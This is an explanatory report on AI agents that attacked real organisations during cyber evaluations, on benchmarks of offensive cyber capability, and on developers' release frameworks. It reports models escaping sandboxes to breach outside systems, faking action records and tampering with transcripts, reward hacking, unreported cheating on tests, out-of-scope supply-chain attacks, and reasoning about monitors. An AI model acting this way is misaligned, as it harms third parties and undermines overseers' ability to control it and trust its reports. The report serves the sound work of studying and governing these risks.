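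On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents in another ExploitGym run were attacking the company's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that agents had used for storage. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies had been investigating the same incident.

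OpenAI announced its role the next day and said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the intruder six days earlier.

The published accounts give different start dates because they count from different events. The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face's record begins early on 9 July, with the agents' activity on the Modal customer's system, and runs for about four and a half days. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July, so they were inside for about two and a half days. Wijk and colleagues start from 26 June because OpenAI included the earlier takeover of the package server in the investigation's scope, though nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

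### The cases at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Willison (2026) quotes totals showing that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and that the incidents involved six of them, four of which affected the same organisation.

All three incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a secret string in a practice system. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains.

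The three models behaved differently, according to BTW Media. Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's systems and reached credentials and production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python software. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into an application and later stopped. Basic weaknesses were enough for the models, which did not need unknown flaws like those OpenAI's agents found. Anthropic had left out its usual classifiers and monitoring, but the models had been through their normal safety training.

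Anthropic later widened its search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four cases in total, all in evaluations built by the same partner, Irregular. Meta and Google also had cases there. A shared supplier can repeat the same mistake for several customers, and each may assume that someone else has checked the network.

Government testers at AISI also had trouble, recording 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This rate is far higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but unsanctioned actions are presumably a much broader category than break-ins at real organisations. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

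In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department and that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither incident involved breaking into anything, but they belong with the others because in each case a model at Anthropic acted on the outside world and the company did not notice at once.

### How long disclosure took

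The table gives the dates for cases made public by October 2026. A dash marks a date that is not established.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on a Modal customer's system | 9–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 13 July, from Hugging Face to Modal | 29 July by Axios |
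| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July by Anthropic |
| Visa applications | May and August | — | — | October by Anthropic |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | — | October by Anthropic |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on it publicly, three days after stopping it. OpenAI connected its agents with the breach nine days after the first theft of data. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

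Anthropic disclosed its own cases in a post on its website, and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) covered the post the next day. The earliest of the three break-ins, in April, had gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after finding the incidents, though it seems to have reached only two of them at first. It went public three days later. The police tip went unnoticed for about two or three months. The first visa applications were at least four months old when Anthropic disclosed them.

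Where the dates are known, nearly all of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, if one applied here, would have done little to shorten the total delay. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Were the models or the tests to blame?

One explanation is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

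The transcripts support this explanation. The instructions ruled out every route except the specified vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 percent faked the record of some of their actions, though only in small experiments and always to deceive an imagined automated scorer rather than a person. Wijk and colleagues also report that one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, so the circumstances did not force every agent to join.

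OpenAI also found signs that training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment.

The transcripts published in August contradict Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The same article quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well have been right, because the agents do not seem to have been trying to damage Hugging Face for its own sake.

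The other explanation is that the developers built bad tests. An agent given an impossible exercise can pass only by cheating, and these exercises account for much of what happened. The 198 exercises that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time than its customers' agents get, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they ran.

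After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model had the standing instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This suggests that the bare test set-up made the behaviour much more likely. The result is only partly reassuring, because a model that needs such instructions may misbehave for anyone who leaves them out. OpenAI produced the figures itself and calls some of them preliminary.

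The Claude cases fit this second explanation better. A model told that everything around it is simulated has some reason to attack whatever it finds, so The Next Web treats the cases as a problem with the supply chain for evaluations. Anthropic has not blamed the supply chain alone. It wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not warned it that "misalignment of this severity was present". It also found what it calls biased reasoning in Mythos 5's incident but could not trace that reasoning to a single cause in training.

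Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release tests. This is a sensible way to separate the two explanations, because if every model faces the same faulty exercise and only some attack things they should leave alone, the difference must lie in the models. The Hugging Face data don't allow this comparison. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents, but that is weak evidence that it was more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol unless we know how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

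IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on monitoring instead. OpenAI had seen the message board in June and let the test continue. It now estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Better monitoring would probably have prevented the break-in, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents attempted one.

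Misalignment seems to have been a real part of the cause of the Hugging Face attack. The faulty exercises gave the agents a reason to cheat and the package server gave them a way out, but the agents also understood that what they were doing was forbidden. A stronger sandbox would have protected Hugging Face without changing how the models responded to obstacles. In the Claude cases, the models were falsely told that nothing was real, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

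The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, because OpenAI and the researchers had agreed to exclude that question. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors and might have given too charitable an account. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

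METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. For now, the evidence that training encouraged the agents to cheat comes from OpenAI's own review. The finding is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders have not checked it.

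## How is a model's ability to attack computer systems measured?

Developers and public institutes measure hacking ability with offensive cyber evaluations, which test how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI's agents were undergoing one of these evaluations when they broke into Hugging Face. The tests range from short puzzles to simulated company networks that a model may spend many hours attacking. Scores depend heavily on the set-up, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what the model started with, what it had to achieve and who, if anyone, was trying to stop it.

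### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the model has to find a hidden flag in a deliberately vulnerable system. A program can check the flag, so scoring takes little effort. AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form).

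In about three years, models went from failing most apprentice-level tasks to passing most expert-level ones. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

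In a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent. Mythos Preview's score had changed since the earlier test by more than the gap between the two models, perhaps because the tasks had changed, so these scores are weak evidence of which model was better.

A CTF usually tests one skill at a time. It also guarantees that there is something to find, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a server with no usable flaw.

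### Exploitation benchmarks

Exploitation benchmarks use vulnerabilities that people have found in real software. In *CyberGym* (2025), the agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the program's unpatched code. It succeeds if it produces a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The input may only crash the program, which falls far short of taking over the machine. Agents sometimes triggered a different flaw from the one described. In a follow-up test, agents searched 431 open-source projects freely and found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

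*ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark in the Hugging Face case, goes further and requires a working attack. Its exercises cover ordinary programs, V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code) and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Testers can vary the security defences, which helps show whether an exploit works only on an unprotected program. *ExploitGym* describes its checks on exploits as reliable, but in July OpenAI's agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. Testers therefore need to check how an agent got its flags as well as count them.

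Both benchmarks give the model a flaw that somebody else has already found. If the flaw has been published, the model's training data may also include a description of it, or even the solution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on this material, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though OpenAI built and ran this test itself.

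Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations, has a harder benchmark called FrontierCyber. It uses real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. Although GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on another exploitation benchmark, it failed most of FrontierCyber's medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top tier, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In the same tests, it solved more of the easy, medium and hard challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also solved none in the top tier.

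### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Testers can count how many runs reach the final goal or how many steps the model completes on average.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development) had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

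The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure on this range revealed little about how well it could attack industrial machinery.

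These ranges were fairly easy targets. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. The agent starts on a machine connected to the network but has no passwords. It must recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

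Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure used in the headlines.

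The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. But they also had an unplanned head start, because a fault in the range's router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. It is still good evidence that the Astra models are stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same head start.

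Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and nobody was watching for intruders. But the range also lacked some common weaknesses, such as careless staff and forgotten old servers. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team.

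### How much can ten runs show?

Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts sounds large, but ten runs are few. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 percent. With 6 in 10, it is about 31 to 83 percent.

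The intervals overlap considerably. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower supports that, but the scores on The Last Ones are only weak evidence for it.

GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI had first reported 2). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, but ten runs each on The Last Ones are too few to show whether the two models are equally capable. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy give a confidence interval of about 76 to 100 percent for its success rate, so the model might fail as often as one time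 in four.

An attacker needs only one success. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, five independent attempts have about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of all failing, and so an 83 percent chance of at least one success. At the two ends of the interval for 3 in 10, the chance of at least one success is about 44 percent and 99 percent. Repeated attempts on one company are not really independent, because the same obstacle may stop all of them and the first failure may alert the defenders. The calculation fits better when a criminal tries five different companies and does not care which one is breached.

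### Task-length estimates

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI assigns a human completion time to each of its narrow tasks, runs models on them and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes at that success rate.

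In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At the newer rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the earlier rate. The trend does not depend on one unusual result, since leaving any single model out of the February calculation gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

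Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI cannot say precisely how much better, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In addition, some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models.

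Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten security professionals. It found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This supports AISI's finding that progress has sped up, although both studies measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans and so share that measure's weaknesses. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote in December that there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow, which is a weaker claim than saying it will continue.

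### Trials of human uplift

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, while the tests above measure what it can do alone. Researchers give the same hacking task to two randomly assigned groups, one with the model and one with only ordinary tools, and compare how many people succeed and how long they take. Such trials are slow and expensive, and volunteers may differ from real attackers in skill and determination.

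AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy. Its December 2025 trends report found that models helped non-experts succeed at biology lab work they could not have done before, but its main cyber figures were for models working without human direction. Claude seems to have given large uplift to the activist who broke into at least 14 organisations with its help, but nobody knows how many of them the activist could have broken into without it.

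A model's solo score can understate or overstate how much it would help human attackers. If the model gets stuck at step 22, a person might get it past that step, and the two together could do far better than the model alone. But a skilled team may gain little from a model that does what the team could already do.

### Attacks that nobody requested

A model may be able to attack outside systems without being inclined to do so. To test that inclination, often called propensity, researchers give the model a legitimate task with set limits and count how often it breaks them, whether or not it completes the task.

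AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra this way and published the results in September 2026. The model carried out a simulated security test with its cyber classifiers turned off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the testers gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. In some runs, it then targeted software outside the scope of its task. It created fake identities, made harmless contributions to an open-source project to win trust, and persuaded a simulated reviewer to accept malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that other people will install.

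Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures reflect both willingness and ability, because a weaker model might try just as often and fail. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

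GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so the reply, which could be read as an invitation, may not fully explain the attacks.

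AISI based the test on earlier incidents, so it is good at finding a known kind of failure but misses new kinds. The 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often the model would attack somebody in everyday use.

### What changes a score?

When testers turn off a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, the score overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the model. It better reflects what someone could get by stealing the model or getting round its safeguards. It may also show what anyone will be able to download, since Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Testers assess the safeguards separately. In the same trends report, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

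Results also depend on the token budget. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write, and testers usually cap how many a model can use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, but up to 100 million for The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so it might have failed every run under a 2.5 million cap. Newer models gain more from large budgets, and AISI has found that raising the cap also changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving.

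Better scaffolding can also raise a score. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable in that a larger budget or better tools could improve them. But the router fault and the missing security team made the range easier, so the models could do worse against a defended company.

There is little good evidence on how much active defenders would lower the scores. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent when an automated defender closed connections and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive AI, and the range is too wide to predict how a particular company would fare.

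Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI defines it as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, and found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often did not report it afterwards, so testers have to read the records of what they did. Discarding these runs can understate a model's ability, because a real attacker would use a prohibited shortcut.

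A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might hide its ability or obey rules it would otherwise break, or it might attack more freely because a test harms no real people. AISI considered this the main limitation of its September results, and it isn't clear in which direction it skewed them. Hiding the test is difficult. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but it checks only the model's written chain of thought, so it would miss any such reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

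Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. OpenAI explains that AISI gave agents live internet access in one evaluation so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in that evaluation. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which was safer but may have given the models another clue that the network was not real.

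## How do cyber test results affect whether a model is released?

A high score on a cyber test usually changes how a developer releases a model, but seldom prevents the release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber risk in its own policy. Two days later, it began releasing the model with limits on its hacking functions. OpenAI held back another model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in tests rather than because of a high cyber score. Developers make these decisions under policies that they wrote and can change.

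### From threat model to sign-off

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published a policy that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The process in these policies begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack what, by which steps and with what result. The Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and looking for the steps where attackers usually get stuck. A model adds the most danger where it helps attackers get past one of those steps. For example, if small criminal groups can already write convincing scam emails but cannot find new flaws in well-maintained software, testing whether a model can find such flaws is more useful than testing whether it can write scam emails.

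The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The framework addresses "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nearly all the intrusions in Anthropic's misuse reports would fall far below that level of harm.

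OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and best scaffolding available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Reaching that score isn't conclusive. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers all the evidence and can ask for slower studies by human testers or outside experts. If a model might be hiding its ability, the framework calls for a better way of drawing that ability out or a cautious upper estimate of it.

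Once the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, a second report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. Against malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a model that attacks without being asked, it might argue that the model reliably follows instructions or that overseers would stop it. It might also argue that the model has no route to outside systems, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face found one.

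The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, so a test score alone doesn't determine whether a model is released. A committee of the board oversees the process.

Safety checks used to focus on the moment of release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during research. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it reached the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That post says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for assessing safeguards, though the difference may only be imprecise wording.

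### What counts as High or Critical?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (decently protected) targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

Critical also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model, given suitable tools, can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human intervention. The second is that the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

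High is meant to describe an increase in a familiar danger, and Critical a danger with no ready precedent. The boundary between them is hard to test. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy range began inside the network, and whether they would count as end-to-end attacks on a hardened target depends on how those terms are interpreted.

Other developers draw the line differently. The table paraphrases some of the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in February 2026.

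| Developer | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network with best-practice protection, automatically and from start to finish |
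| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through scams and fraud at scale |

Meta's first threshold is the easiest for an outsider to check. Someone could build a fully patched network protected by multi-factor authentication and test whether the model can break in. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds depend more on words like "significantly" and "sufficient". The Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what counts as significant help, which makes their policies hard to compare.

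It still prefers thresholds of this kind to the alternatives. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A threshold based on the probability of harm would be better, but no one can estimate that probability reliably.

Most of the policies focus on models that turn unskilled people into capable attackers, and they generally do not discuss help for highly skilled groups, such as the Russian spies who used agents to rebuild their malware. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help given to many people. A model that made thousands of amateurs slightly better at hacking might do more damage than one that helped a single group carry out a major attack, yet no individual test of the first model would look alarming.

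### What have the companies promised to withhold?

In its framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Both promises depend on standards OpenAI sets for itself. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards do not say how much assurance they must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair to make of the word "sufficiently", which two careful people could read very differently. The promises still have some value because OpenAI also undertakes to publish its reasons for major releases. If it explains poorly why a dangerous model is safe enough, it has more to lose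 than a company that says nothing.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability does less good once attackers can get it elsewhere. But this means the least careful company able to build such a model can influence everyone else's standards. The clause may soon matter if open-weight models catch up with Astra.

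Anthropic moved in a similar direction when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy later in February 2026, after the Forum compiled its table. Semafor reported then that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Forum describes thresholds generally, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, as triggers for further assessment or safeguards and as a guide to when a developer should restrict development or release. Crossing a threshold in the table therefore does not by itself prohibit development or release.

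Some of these policies now serve a legal purpose too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it still relies on the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks. The new framework describes cyber risk partly as lowering the barriers for malicious actors. This is closer to the other developers' thresholds than to the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, which mostly describe what the model can do rather than who is using it.

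### How Astra reached Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag test in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

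A developer can treat a model as dangerous and apply safeguards before it has proved that the model needs them. This seems sensible when tests can miss part of a model's ability, but some customers may face restrictions on a model that was never dangerous enough to justify them.

OpenAI faced the same kind of decision at a higher level with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the previous night that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's parameters. It also began monitoring Astra's chain of thought wherever the model worked as an agent.

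On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, which the company attributed to Astra and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring rules, staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

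OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra as Critical four days later. It relied on benchmark results and on tests in which experts had the model attack well-protected software. In one test, Astra built an exploit that took over a browser when it opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These attacks are much closer to the framework's definition of Critical than a capture-the-flag score would be.

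OpenAI had promised to halt development, but it paused only part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. That may be consistent with its framework, because the halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI spent August doing so. But the framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewriting was under way on 18 August, when the company already suspected that Astra had reached that level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as unfinished. OpenAI seems to have worked out what a Critical model required while it was already developing one, so nobody outside the company could have known in advance which safeguards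 would be enough to end the pause.

### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI concluded that they were, and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or misalignment.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, an encouraging result compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker making eight independent attempts would still have about an even chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). But the request would also have to get past separate classifiers, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. The refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed against all of these protections.

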